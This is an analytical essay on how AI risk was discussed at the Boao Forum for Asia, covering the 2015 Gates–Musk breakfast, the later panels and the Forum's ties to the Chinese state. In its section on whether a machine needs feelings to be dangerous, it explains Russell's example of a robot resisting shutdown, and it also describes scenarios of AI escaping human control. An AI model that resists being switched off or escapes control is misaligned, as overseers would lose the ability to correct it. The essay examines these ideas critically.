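# AI risk and governance at the Boao Forum for Asia, 2015 to 2025

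## What the Boao Forum is and what records it leaves

The Boao Forum for Asia is a non-profit organisation that holds a conference every spring in Boao, a small coastal town in Hainan, an island province in the far south of China. Heads of government, company chiefs and scholars attend about four days of speeches and panels, mostly about trade, finance and development. Artificial intelligence (AI) was among the topics by 2015, when Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, questioned Bill Gates and Elon Musk about it.

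### Founding, rules and money

Three former leaders, Fidel Ramos of the Philippines, Bob Hawke of Australia and Morihiro Hosokawa of Japan, proposed the forum in 1998 as an Asian counterpart to the World Economic Forum, which gathers politicians and business people each winter in Davos, Switzerland. According to *Boao Forum For Asia*, a profile on the development-sector website Devex, Hu Jintao, then China's vice president, told Ramos and Hawke in Beijing in October 1999 that China would support the project. In 2000 the governments of 26 countries agreed to it, and the Chinese government approved Hainan as the site. The founding conference met in Boao in February 2001, with President Jiang Zemin among the speakers, and annual conferences followed from 2002.

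The nickname "Asian Davos" comes from that model. Beijing Review (2015), a state-run magazine, also pointed to the two forums' similar mission statements and their choice of small places as permanent homes. The nickname fits the Forum's format but does not show how close the Forum is to the Chinese government, which matters more when weighing what panellists say there.

On paper, the Forum belongs to its members. Under the Boao Forum for Asia's *Charter* (2008), which members ratified in 2003 and can amend, full members meet once a year and elect a board of directors. The 2003 text provided for eleven directors, at most four from any one country. The board appoints a secretary-general to run the Secretariat, which organises the meetings and raises the money. Each founding country has a chief representative on an advisory council.

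The Forum's income comes from membership and participation fees, donations, government grants, events and services, and interest. The Charter doesn't specify the share from each source, so it doesn't show how far the Forum depends on the Chinese government or on any company. Companies with "diamond" or "platinum" membership can vote, recommend topics for the annual conference, get priority as sponsors and, for an extra charge, commission their own seminars. Other companies are partners. Deloitte's *The Boao Forum for Asia* describes the accounting firm's 15 years as the Forum's "Intellectual Supporting Partner".

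### Ties to the Chinese state

The Forum is officially non-governmental, and Xinhua, the state news agency, describes it that way in *Boao Forum for Asia Annual Conference 2025 opens in Hainan* (2025). But its Charter binds it to China's constitution and laws, and serving and retired Chinese officials hold senior posts. Mu Hong announced the dates of the next conference in September 2026, according to Beijing Review's *Boao Forum for Asia Annual Conference 2027 to be Held* (2026). Mu is vice chairman of the Forum's board, China's chief representative to the Forum, and a vice chairman of the country's top political advisory body.

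Opinions differ on how much this matters. The South China Morning Post's *Has China's answer to Davos lost its shine*, an account of the 2019 conference, quotes the American scholar Kent Calder, who called that year's new leadership "uniquely global". The chairman was Ban Ki-moon, the former head of the United Nations, but the vice-chairman was a former governor of China's central bank and the secretary-general had been a vice foreign minister. Tony Dong Bin, who ran a business federation in Beijing, told the newspaper that the Forum was "now driven by the Foreign Ministry". An earlier secretary-general of the Forum had created Dong's federation, which gives his remark some weight but may also mean he held a grudge.

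The opening speeches carry the most official weight. On 10 April 2018 President Xi Jinping used his to announce that China would relax its limits on foreign ownership of banks, securities firms and insurers, and later carmakers. It would also cut tariffs on imported cars within the year and strengthen its intellectual property office. Xi spoke during a trade dispute with the United States (Mothership, *PM Wong is attending China's Boao Forum*, 2026), and the speech was televised across China. A year later Premier Li Keqiang gave the keynote. The Boao Forum for Asia lists four other prime ministers as speakers at that session, from Laos, Luxembourg, São Tomé and Príncipe, and South Korea, along with the chairmen of a Saudi chemicals company and a Korean conglomerate.

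The political importance of each year's conference varies with the rank of the Chinese keynote speaker. Xi launched a diplomatic programme, the Global Security Initiative, at Boao in 2022. The speaker in 2025 was Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, and in 2026 it was Zhao Leji, who ranks third in the Communist Party. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced Zhao's appearance three days ahead in *Zhao Leji to Attend the Boao Forum for Asia Annual Conference 2026* (2026).

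Some regular guests also think the discussion has become tamer. In *China's 'Davos' loses lustre as debate dims, face time with leaders fades*, Cash (2026) reported for Reuters that attendees of Boao and a second Chinese conference found controversial subjects missing and debate weaker than before. The Forum's secretary-general, Zhang Jun, would probably not dispute all of this. In TVB News' *Boao Forum opens in Hainan, promotes consensus as Asia anchors global growth* (2026), he describes the aim as building consensus through dialogue, not courting controversy. Both reports date from 2026, so they are weak evidence about the mood in earlier years such as 2015. Still, Boao panellists speak with senior officials close by, so their silence about a danger may reflect politeness as much as a settled opinion.

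### Formats, topics and speakers

The 2015 forum held more than 70 discussions, including open sessions, closed-door sessions and television debates. Topics included AI, 3D printing, food safety, shadow banking and the effect of smog on health. By 2026 the programme had shrunk to nearly 50 events, for about 2,000 delegates.

The Boao Forum for Asia's *Conference Agenda* (2019) shows how the formats differ. An ordinary session lasts 75 minutes, with a moderator and usually five to eight panellists in a hotel ballroom or conference hall. A "TV session" has the same length and structure, but the moderator is usually a professional host, often from China Media Group, the state broadcaster. For the "IT Leaders Roundtable" of 27 March 2019, one of the roundtables for chief executives, the organisers published a time, a room and the words "Invitation Only", but no guest list or questions.

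Some closed sessions leave a record. The Forum's institute wrote up a closed evening roundtable of technology leaders in the Boao Forum for Asia's *2045 请回答* (2017) ("2045, please reply"), and named all 19 guests. Sessions listed as open can also be closed. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2019 the organisers made a panel on free trade zones private at the last minute and dropped the live stream without giving a reason.

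Under the Charter, the Forum's research institute identifies the theme and sub-topics of the conference, full members may recommend others, and the Secretariat arranges the meetings. A technology company with full membership could therefore propose a panel on its own business. The Charter has no rule on who picks the panellists. The Secretariat probably does, since it organises the meetings, but the government evidently has a say over its own officials. Three senior economic officials, including the central bank governor, disappeared from the 2019 list of speakers in a week when trade talks were due in Beijing.

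### What each kind of record can show

An agenda shows what the organisers wanted discussed, but not whether the panellists kept to it. For the 2019 session "The Era of 'AI+'", the organisers asked which commercial uses of AI had succeeded, which industries would come next, and what would happen to jobs. They asked nothing about accidents, misuse or control. They were willing to put risks on the programme, since for a session on data the day before they raised threats to privacy and asked what the law and the government could do. The risk they chose for AI that year was unemployment.

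The main source is the session summary, a short account of each discussion written by the Forum's institute. The institute writes these quickly. The 2017 roundtable ended at 10:30 p.m., and its summary is dated the same day. The summaries follow much the same format, giving the time, place, moderator and panellists, then a list of unattributed "key points", then a longer paraphrase under the speakers' names. Some exist in two languages, such as the Boao Forum for Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and its Chinese counterpart, *人工智能* (2017).

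The key points need careful reading because they do not always show who held a view. One in the Chinese text of 2017 is that AI replacing humans still exists only in science-fiction films, but the list does not show whether one of the six panelists said this or all six agreed.

It is harder to detect what the institute leaves out, but the opening session of 2018 offers a rare chance to check. The Boao Forum for Asia's *开幕式* (2018) ("Opening ceremony") names eight guest speakers besides Xi, including the heads of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but all ten of its key points restate Xi's speech. Christine Lagarde of the IMF warned of a digital divide, the gap between people who can use digital technology and those who cannot, and her warning appears only as a line in the paraphrase. AI panels have no president on them, so their summaries probably favor one speaker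 less. Even so, the absence of a danger from a summary of an AI session is only weak evidence that nobody raised it.

Chinese state media add quotations and descriptive detail, but they have an interest in the Forum's success. Xinhua's *Experts at Boao forum express optimism about AI but urge oversight* (2024) reduces a whole panel to the two attitudes in its headline. China Daily (2026) credits Zhang Yaqin, a computer scientist and former president of Baidu, with first proposing "AI+" at Boao a decade earlier, and notes that the phrase entered the government's annual work report in 2024. The shared slogan does not establish that officials took the idea from a Boao panel, though it would be striking evidence of the Forum's influence if they did.

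Independent reporters are a better source on what the organisers would rather not advertise, such as the cancelled live stream, but they come mostly to cover trade and diplomacy. For example, Semafor's *China courts foreign businesses at 'Asia's Davos'* (2025) is about tariffs and foreign investment.

A full video recording is the best record because it preserves exact words, tone and the question that prompted an answer. CCTV+'s *China-Boao Forum/AI* (2026), a package from the state broadcaster's video agency, by contrast, consists of short soundbites between aerial shots of the venue. In one soundbite, an Australian investor talks about green steel for data centres.

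Searches also return two other conferences that are easy to mistake for this one. The Entrepreneurs Boao Forum, which Xinhua and its affiliates have held since 2016, meets in the same town in December. Xinhua's *共赴智能经济之约* (2026) previews an edition on the "intelligent economy". The China Development Forum, the second conference in the Reuters report, takes place in Beijing under a research centre of China's cabinet.

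### Whose opinions they are

The Chinese elite at Boao consists of company heads, leading scientists, officials, and the state-media hosts who moderate. I include the hosts because they steer the discussion. Tian Wei of the state channel CGTN, for example, moderated the 2017 panel on AI. These are prominent people who accepted an invitation, and the executives among them had products to sell, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion, or even of Chinese AI researchers.

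Many of the people on stage are not part of that elite. Four of the six panellists in 2017 worked for mainland Chinese companies or universities, compared with two of six in 2018 and three of six in 2019. The other two in 2017 came from Hanson Robotics and Stanford. The Boao Forum for Asia's *让人工智能"落地"* (2018) ("Bringing AI down to earth") includes executives of Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek alongside others from Microsoft, Samsung, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and a British health start-up. An unattributed key point from such a panel could have come from Samsung as easily as from iFlytek, so only statements attributed to a named Chinese speaker can count as Chinese views. An employer is only a rough guide to whether a speaker is Chinese, since Chinese scientists also work for foreign firms.

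### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A single system that could draft a contract, fix a program and plan a laboratory experiment, each as well as a competent professional, would be close to AGI.

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

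Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself to so many outside computers that its operators cannot shut it down. Chinese officials also use the idea. Former vice science minister Li Meng said at the China Development Forum that people must firmly prevent AI from gaining abilities beyond human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理* ("AI governance") (2026).

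AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. One example is a law that makes a company test a chatbot for dangerous advice before releasing it.

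## 2015: Robin Li questions Bill Gates and Elon Musk

### The breakfast on 29 March

On the last morning of the 2015 conference, Robin Li hosted a breakfast meeting with Bill Gates and Elon Musk on "Technology and Innovation for a Sustainable Future". Musk ran the carmaker Tesla, and Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, co-chaired a charitable foundation. The Boao Forum for Asia's *Select List of Delegates* (2015) includes all three. The breakfast was probably a late addition. A draft agenda dated 5 March (Boao Forum for Asia, 2015) lists only two breakfasts for that day, one for women leaders and one for financiers.

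The conversation also covered starting companies, philanthropy, self-driving cars and the merits of technocratic government, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015), from the technology blog 33rd Square. A video exists, but Weintraub (2015) called it "not a great recording" in *Baidu CEO Robin Li interviews Bill Gates and Elon Musk*.

Li brought up Musk's much-quoted remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon". He then told Musk that Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, had likened worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Musk rejected the comparison. Li next asked Gates, who thought the risk was just as serious as Musk did.

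Half an hour after that breakfast slot ended, the Forum had a full panel on the same worry, "Artificial Intelligence: Devil, or Angel?" The organisers introduced it with warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and asked whether AI would "get out of control with disastrous consequences for mankind". The draft agenda lists six panellists, including Yu Kai of Baidu's deep-learning institute and Ben Goertzel, chairman of the Artificial General Intelligence Society. The organisers were willing to put loss of control on the programme in 2015, but their questions for the "AI+" session four years later went no further than jobs.

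### Musk's nuclear analogy

Musk compared AI to nuclear research. "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult," he said, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He concluded that people should put "vastly more effort" into making AI safe than into advancing it. He said AI might turn out well or badly, but the bad case could be equivalent to a nuclear meltdown.

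The argument assumes that capability is easier to achieve than control, and that the first serious failure could do too much damage for people to learn from it. Nuclear history gives mixed support for the first assumption. Fusion fits it well, since engineers set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and still have no commercial fusion power station. But physicists ran a controlled fission chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. How far control lags behind power depends on the technology, and the analogy doesn't show whether AI is more like fusion or fission.

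Musk's conclusion is also hard to turn into a budget. Researchers often need a capable model to study how it fails, and some of their work advances both safety and capability. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. A weaker version of the argument is that if control takes longer to develop than capability, people should start on it earlier. This version doesn't depend on the right ratio of spending.

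### Gates's argument for a fast takeoff

Gates recommended that the audience read *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Much of the book concerns the speed of what Bostrom calls the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, which would leave people too little time to adjust. He called a takeoff of months or years moderate and one of decades or centuries slow. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought people should take fast and moderate ones seriously.

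Gates gave his own short argument for the fast version, which 33rd Square quotes at length. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Evolution has given people a "general purpose learning algorithm", which turns experience into knowledge.
2. The algorithm runs on bad hardware. The brain is slow, its memory is small, and it can pass data to other brains only through "this funny mouth thing". Each new brain starts from nothing and has to learn to walk.
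3. Nobody had yet written such an algorithm in software, but at some point somebody will.
4. Silicon has none of the brain's handicaps, so the machine will be superhuman "almost as soon as" it has the algorithm.
5. It can then read the whole internet. People have been building "the content base for the superintelligence" without meaning to.

Gates added that "it's not clear you'll even know when you're just at the human level". Bostrom similarly suggests in the book that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein may be small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a quickly improving system would cross the whole human range in very little time.

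The weakest step is probably the move from the third to the fourth, because it assumes that the algorithm arrives all at once. If learning depends on many separate parts, engineers will copy them one by one and the machine will improve gradually. The economist Robin Hanson explained his doubts about a "hard" (fast) takeoff in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), which covered complexity among other topics.

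Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since partly tested the argument. Gates was right about the text machines would learn from, since companies train these models to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. He was also right about copying, since a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model without training each one separately.

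However, he had the order wrong. In his account the algorithm comes first and the reading afterwards, but language models got most of their ability from the reading itself, gradually, as companies spent more on computing and found better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph in 2019, and ChatGPT could hold a useful conversation in late 2022. By 2026 the best models could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still made mistakes in routine office work. Progress was visible for at least seven years, which is moderate at the fastest on Bostrom's scale. The unevenness does support Gates's remark about not noticing human level, though for a different reason, because a system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others doesn't reach human level at any one moment.

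A defender of Gates could reply that his prediction hasn't been tested yet. A child learns to speak from millions of words, while a language model is trained on trillions, so perhaps engineers still lack the brain's algorithm and the jump will come when they find it. This may be true, but it makes the prediction very hard to refute, because any slow progress can be blamed on the missing algorithm. A fast takeoff could also happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a possibility that Gates didn't mention at Boao and that the record of language models so far doesn't rule out.

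### Li's "China Brain" and Ng's doubts

Li had his own reasons for raising AI. Earlier that month he had proposed a "China Brain", a state-backed national AI project. Wan (2015) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes* that Li suggested the government, and the People's Liberation Army in particular, should help make China a world leader in AI. He wanted the project to be open and market-driven. Baidu, with its deep-learning institute and the scientists it had hired, would have been an obvious beneficiary.

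Gates called it "fantastic" that China was paying for more basic research, but warned that a government must be careful how it structures its relationship with innovation. His example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the country's trade ministry started in 1982. He said the Japanese had picked "very specific goals and approaches", which was "the wrong way to go". The ministry had backed specialized parallel machines for running logic programs, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them.

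Gates called superintelligence a huge challenge and, at the same breakfast, encouraged a government to fund computer science. These positions were compatible because he had never proposed going slower. In an interview that January, which the forum post *Bill Gates* reprints, he distinguished two threats. One was that AI would replace workers faster than societies could adapt, which he thought might become serious in 20 to 30 years. The other was "strong AI", a system that controls resources and whose goals conflict with people's. He said that both deserved study and that neither was a reason to stop or slow down.

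The only AI risk Ng accepted was the threat to jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he was unconcerned about killer robots but expected AI to take people's work. His reason, which he gave in the Mars comparison, was that killer robots were too remote a danger for anyone to do useful work on yet.

Much of the disagreement between Ng and Gates is about how quickly AI would become superhuman. It is reasonable to wait until the danger is clear if AI improves in visible steps, but if it goes from harmless to superhuman in days, the safety work has to be done beforehand. Eleven years later, both positions look somewhat wrong. Capable AI arrived much sooner than Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars suggested, and much less suddenly than Gates expected.

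The session reveals less about what the Chinese elite thought of AI risk than its fame suggests. Both warnings came from Americans. Li asked the questions, and that month he proposed building AI faster, with the army's help. He was willing to discuss the danger at Boao and to bring up his own chief scientist's dismissal of it as a counterpoint, but that doesn't mean he shared the worry.

### How Chinese and Western outlets told it

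China Daily (2015), an English-language state newspaper, presented the breakfast as a discussion of innovation. Its longer report, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), gave AI a separate section and self-driving cars similar attention. Musk expected self-driving cars to be mass-produced in five years if the technology was ready. He said a full changeover would take far longer, because the world had 2 billion cars and built only 100 million a year.

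Liu kept the gist of Musk's warning. Musk still says that releasing energy is easy and controlling it is hard, and that AI may "even bring disaster". He is not against developing AI, but "we cannot rush". However, Liu reduced his conclusion, that vastly more effort should go into safety than into capability, to the statement that "security is required and necessary", which no AI company would dispute. Liu also dropped the word "nuclear" and has Musk talk of "arms" instead.

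China Daily quoted Gates less accurately. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, reported that Gates had called the institute's new research programme on beneficial AI, which Musk had paid for, "absolutely fantastic". China Daily's version of the compliment was "Elon has invested in the development of AI, which is very good", which turned a gift to safety research into an investment in AI. The newspaper also attributed part of Gates's argument about the brain to Musk, and made it sound like a plan, something "we are hoping to achieve through silicon".

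A clumsy translation into Chinese and back probably explains most of this, because a censor who wanted to hide the danger would hardly have left in the word "disaster". Even so, someone who knew the session only from China Daily would have learned that two famous Americans advised care, but not how much priority Musk gave to safety or why Gates thought the time might be short.

The Western safety institutes were delighted. "We're honored," Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* on 8 April. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and the Cambridge centre both quoted the nuclear analogy and Gates's recommendation of the book. These notices are a better source for the wording than China Daily, but they are just as selective. The institutes were small and young and needed famous supporters, and they left out the China Brain. The Cambridge notice calls the host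 "Roblin Li" and the Oxford one "Robert Li", which suggests that neither institute was following the Chinese side closely.

### The three men since

In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to Tegmark's institute and helped create OpenAI, whose stated goal, according to The New York Times (2018), was superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. He now has his own AI company, xAI. In a June 2025 talk to young engineers, available in Chinese translation as *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025) ("Digital superintelligence, multiplanetary life, how to be useful"), he predicted that digital superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, certainly in 2026. He has also become more cheerful about what follows. According to Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026), a summary of a long podcast, he called the transition to abundance "bumpy" but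 inevitable. This career is hard to reconcile with his 2015 advice to spend far more on safety than on progress, unless he believes that others will build the technology anyway and that he would do it more carefully.

Gates eventually moved in the other direction. By early 2023 he and Musk no longer sounded alike. *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'* (Mollman, 2023) contrasted Musk's phrase with Gates's "there's no threat". That July Gates opposed the temporary halt to AI development that Musk had backed, arguing that defenders need the newest tools as much as criminals do (Fortune, 2023). In January 2026 his main worry about AI was that a small group would use open-source tools to design a biological weapon, according to GeekWire.

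His essay of 26 August 2026, "The turbulent AI era is here", goes much further. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that Gates calls for making the risks "the world's top priority". Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that the dangers he names include systems that people may struggle to control. The lawyers Forrest and Caravello, who discussed the essay on their podcast, report in *Bill Gates on the "Turbulent AI Era"* that he would now support a credible plan to slow AI development worldwide, if anyone produced one. This is a change from 2015 and 2023, when he rejected slowing down. He also wants new national and international institutions, with the international one modelled partly on nuclear inspections, a more practical use of the comparison that Musk made over breakfast.

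Of the three men, Li has changed his views the least. In a signed 2025 article for the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, he welcomed the government's support for large AI models and promised that Baidu would keep investing in them. On ethics and lost jobs, he said that AI should assist people and that China should train more people to work with it, according to a summary by the technology site ijiwei. In *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, an interview with Campbell (2026) for Time, Li argued that applications matter more than chips or models alone, and talked about digital humans and Baidu's driverless taxis.

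## 2016 to 2022: from AlphaGo to AI in industry

### The television debate after AlphaGo

On 15 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, completed a four-to-one win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Nine days later six panellists at the Boao Forum for Asia debated on television whether machines would overtake people. According to the Forum's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), four of the six expected AI to beat human intelligence by 2045 or sooner, and four thought machines could become conscious. The 2045 date probably comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long forecast a "singularity" in that year, after which machines would far surpass people.

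Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who ran Microsoft's research in Asia, was one of the doubters. According to the Forum's Chinese summary, he saw no need to worry about computers becoming smarter than people, because machines could learn skills fairly easily but could not create. He argued that people write all of a computer's algorithms and can't even predict which algorithm they themselves will think of tomorrow. He took a similar view of feelings, saying that Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice could cheer up a sad user only because people had programmed it to.

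Wang Xiaochuan, head of the search company Sogou, had predicted a 5–0 win for AlphaGo and expected machines to win at every board game. He was less sure about open-ended problems. He said that in very short-term share trading the data are limited and a machine has the advantage, but over a day or a month the wider economy and insider dealing also move prices, and the machine may do no better than a person. He added that machines would never have the morals, emotions or sense of life and death that people had acquired through surviving and reproducing.

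Max Yuan (Yuan Hui), founder of the chatbot company Xiao-i, disagreed. He thought robots would sooner or later become self-aware, and that people were creating "a new species". His best example, a chatbot Xiao-i released in 2004, hardly supports this. One man exchanged 1,296 messages with it without noticing that it was a machine, but Yuan said people had taught it all its answers. Yuan also had a business to promote. A World Economic Forum profile, *yuan hui*, lists large state banks, China Mobile and Huawei among Xiao-i's customers.

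Ben Goertzel, by then chief scientist of the investment firm Aidyia, made the most radical forecast. He pointed out that AlphaGo was a special-purpose program, while a person can learn a new game without anyone rewriting their brain. He expected AI to close that gap soon, and said its ultimate use would be to program other AI. AI programming other AI is the route to a fast takeoff that Gates had left out a year earlier, but Goertzel doesn't draw a warning from it in either summary.

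Liu Qingfeng, chairman of iFlytek, was between the two camps. He explained that AlphaGo had studied only 160,000 games, or about 30 million positions, and he expected machines to keep getting stronger. But he called AlphaGo's victory a human one, since people had built it, and thought machines had a long way to go in understanding meaning and context. He said they didn't need to copy the brain to get there, just as aeroplanes don't fly like birds.

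The English summary names only Hon and Wang as dissenters on the first question, which puts Liu and the actor and investor Ren Quan among the "four of six". But in the longer Chinese text, neither Liu nor Ren predicts that AI would overtake people or become conscious. The summary's counts may come from a show of hands.

Nobody on the panel sounds frightened, including those who expected conscious machines. The English summary has a short passage on whether AI will one day rule people, but it doesn't name the speakers. Some panellists accepted AI as part of life as long as everything stayed under human control. Others thought it might end up keeping order in the human world and protecting people from disasters. That would be a form of loss of control, but these panellists seem to have liked the idea. The Chinese summary has no such passage.

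The next day's panel on the future of the internet also dismissed the singularity, which the Forum's summary almost certainly mistranslated with a Chinese word for "singleness". Yossi Vardi, an Israeli technology investor, said that people have judgement and values and that it would be a long time before anyone turned the brain into mathematics. Douglas Flynn, chairman of an Australian data-centre company, was more worried that the technology would fall into the hands of people with bad motives or authoritarian governments. The institute even printed his remark about governments. Liang Jianzhang of the travel company Ctrip, the Chinese speaker who named a danger, was concerned about unemployment and about people losing their motivation to work and live.

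### An afternoon and an evening in 2017

The two AI sessions of 25 March 2017 appear at first to conflict. In the afternoon, six panellists discussed AI in a session titled "Dialogue with Scientists". The English summary's key point about science fiction is that AI replacing people is "impossible in reality in today's world". The weaker claim in the Chinese summary is only that this cannot happen yet.

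When the panel discussed whether AI could replace people, Lu Bai, a neuroscientist at Tsinghua University, answered "absolutely not." He divided the brain's work into sensation, movement, memory, emotion and cognition, and said machines lacked the last two. Wang Xiaochuan agreed that replacement was absolutely impossible in today's society. "People are stupid, but machines are more stupid," he said. Two generations of AI had failed, in the 1960s and the 1980s, because people gave machines rules and answers that the machines couldn't understand. The third generation learned routines from huge amounts of repetition. But the Stanford physicist Zhang Shoucheng thought machine learning would surely reach the human level in time, and Goertzel thought the field was already moving from narrow to general AI. Wang and Zhang could both have been right, since Wang was talking about the present and Zhang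 about the future.

Lu, Wang and Goertzel also attended that evening's closed roundtable, "2045, please reply". Its key points include a demand from Liu Jiangfeng, head of the phone maker Coolpad, that people draw ethical limits before making any breakthrough in AI. His examples were about privacy, such as governments collecting large numbers of fingerprints. They also include a demand from Chen Gang, co-founder of the travel site Mafengwo, that the pace of AI stay under human control. Chen wanted AI to remain an aid while people made the decisions. Neither is on record as saying who should draw the limits or who could slow a company down. Liu's rule would also be very strict if taken literally, because researchers seldom know in advance which experiment will be a breakthrough.

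Hao Jingfang, a science-fiction writer who had won a Hugo Award the year before, gave the warning closest to those of 2015. She expected future AI to be a network, unlike the separate robots in films. She argued that if superintelligent AI became widespread and people also had chips in their brains, it could control people fairly easily because it would control all their devices. Her argument depends on an extremely capable system and widely connected devices, but not on the system having feelings. Its weakness is the assumption that one AI could take over devices from many manufacturers, each with its own security.

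Wang's answer to the idea of living machines went roughly like this.

1. A robot with feelings and self-awareness would be alive, which means that it could keep itself going.
2. A living machine might threaten people's safety.
3. Engineers can't build one, and people wouldn't choose to.

The second half of the third step was open to doubt even at that session. Goertzel, whose life's work was general AI, thought engineers might give machines human-like consciousness, perhaps with a quantum computer. Wang's sense of what was technically possible was also unreliable. Less than six years before ChatGPT appeared, he said that a machine able to express thoughts in writing would basically count as strong AI, and that even 30 years might not be enough to build it.

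The most practical exchange was about self-driving cars. Dai Wei, founder of the bicycle-sharing company ofo, wanted a central system to direct a city's traffic, because individual drivers know too little to choose well. Hu Song, head of the data company Haizhi, found it frightening to give an AI such power through the cloud. He said that even if people could build a driving AI, they should isolate it from the physical controls. Since a self-driving car has to steer itself, he probably meant that a remote system might suggest routes but shouldn't be able to work the brakes. Shan Shiguang, a face-recognition researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was also cautious. He said a machine can learn hundreds of kinds of driving behaviour from examples, but there is little data on accidents and malfunctions because they are rare.

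### Does a machine need creativity or feelings to be dangerous?

Hon, Lu and Wang were each reassured by something that machines lacked. Hon repeated his argument in 2018. According to the Forum's summary, he saw no evidence that machines would soon overtake people, and he said people still wrote all the programs. He thought creativity should be the test because the definition of intelligence kept changing.

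The point about programs was weak from the start. DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaGo's learning procedure, but they didn't write its moves, some of which astonished professional players. A few hours before the 2016 debate, Wang himself had said in a dialogue with the entrepreneur Liang Dong that a machine whose goal is to win at a board game can leave human experience behind and develop a completely different style.

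Earlier supposed limits on machines had not lasted either. In the television debate, the host, Chen Weihong, recalled that people used to think Go was safe from machines because a game could take up to 10^170 forms. Creativity was the next supposed limit, and it seems unlikely to hold now that AI systems prove new theorems. Anyone who accepted Hon's reasoning in 2016 should therefore be worried today.

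A bigger problem is the assumption that machines less intelligent than people are harmless. One bad update to Hu Song's remote driving system could injure thousands of people, even though the system has no creativity or feelings. Lu's argument has the same problem. A machine without emotions may be unable to replace a nurse or a friend, but it may still be able to hurt people, and it would have no compassion to restrain it.

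The version about consciousness also circulated outside Boao. In July 2017 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience in Beijing that inorganic beings would gradually bring organic humans to an end. In a discussion published in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017), Yu Hai agreed with Harari that machines have intelligence but no consciousness. He argued that Harari's forecast fails completely unless the machines are conscious.

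This argument holds only if a system must be conscious to pursue a goal, and AlphaGo pursued victory without being conscious. Having a goal, in the sense that matters for safety, means choosing actions because they lead to a certain result. Staying switched on helps achieve almost any result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death.

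Wang's own definition of life does not require feelings either. In the 2016 dialogue he gave two conditions, stable traits and the ability to copy oneself. The Morris worm, a program that spread through thousands of computers in 1988, came close to meeting both.

Hon was right that a system that can't think of anything new is easier to predict and confine, and AlphaGo could only play Go. That was a good reason to be calm about the AI of 2016, but not about later systems.

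### 2018 and 2019: uses, jobs and data

By 2018 the organisers had turned to the commercial use of AI. The Boao Forum for Asia (2018) programme introduced the session "Put AI to Work" with the slogan "ABC", for artificial intelligence, big data and cloud computing. The session summary attributes AI's past failures to the lack of large-scale commercial use. Pandaily's *Chinese Business Leaders on the Future of Technology* (2018) reported that AI, 5G and smart driving were in fashion that year.

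Most of the panel answered similarly. Zhu Guang of Baidu expected every industry to combine with AI within five to ten years, and Liu Qingfeng expected everyone to have an AI assistant in the same period. The older argument about machines surpassing people came up only in a short disagreement. Dan Vahdat, founder of the British health start-up Medopad, said machines would surpass people unless people merged with them, and Hon gave his reply about creativity.

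The programme now covered risks to jobs and personal data. For "The Future of Production", the organisers treated it as certain that robots and AI would threaten manual work. At "Put AI to Work", Shim Eun Soo of Samsung said that users worried about privacy because so much AI ran in the cloud, and that Samsung was improving its chips to protect users. Two days earlier, a panel on the digital economy had argued about who owns data. According to the summary, the American entrepreneur Jeffrey Wernick complained that companies profit from people's data without their consent, and the writer Kevin Kelly replied that nobody can really own data. Kelly also expected ethical problems as people and machines worked together, but named none.

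In 2019 the slogan was "AI+". *A breakdown of AI+ in 100 seconds* (Guo, 2019), made for CGTN, explained it as the deep integration of AI with old and new industries. The Chinese agenda worded the session's title slightly more tentatively, as a question: "Has the 'AI+' era arrived?" The Boao Forum for Asia's web page for the session, *The Era of "AI+"*, has photographs of the speakers, including Max Yuan and Baidu's Watson Yin, but no account of what they said.

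None of the 39 numbered sessions in the 2019 agenda was about governing AI. The closest was "Frontier Technology and Sustainable Development", for which the organisers asked whether existing global governance could meet countries' changing needs, mainly with the technology gap between rich and poor countries in mind. A session on public security mentioned AI, but as a tool for the security industry. The session on reforming global governance was about multilateralism and who should write international rules, and its description didn't mention AI.

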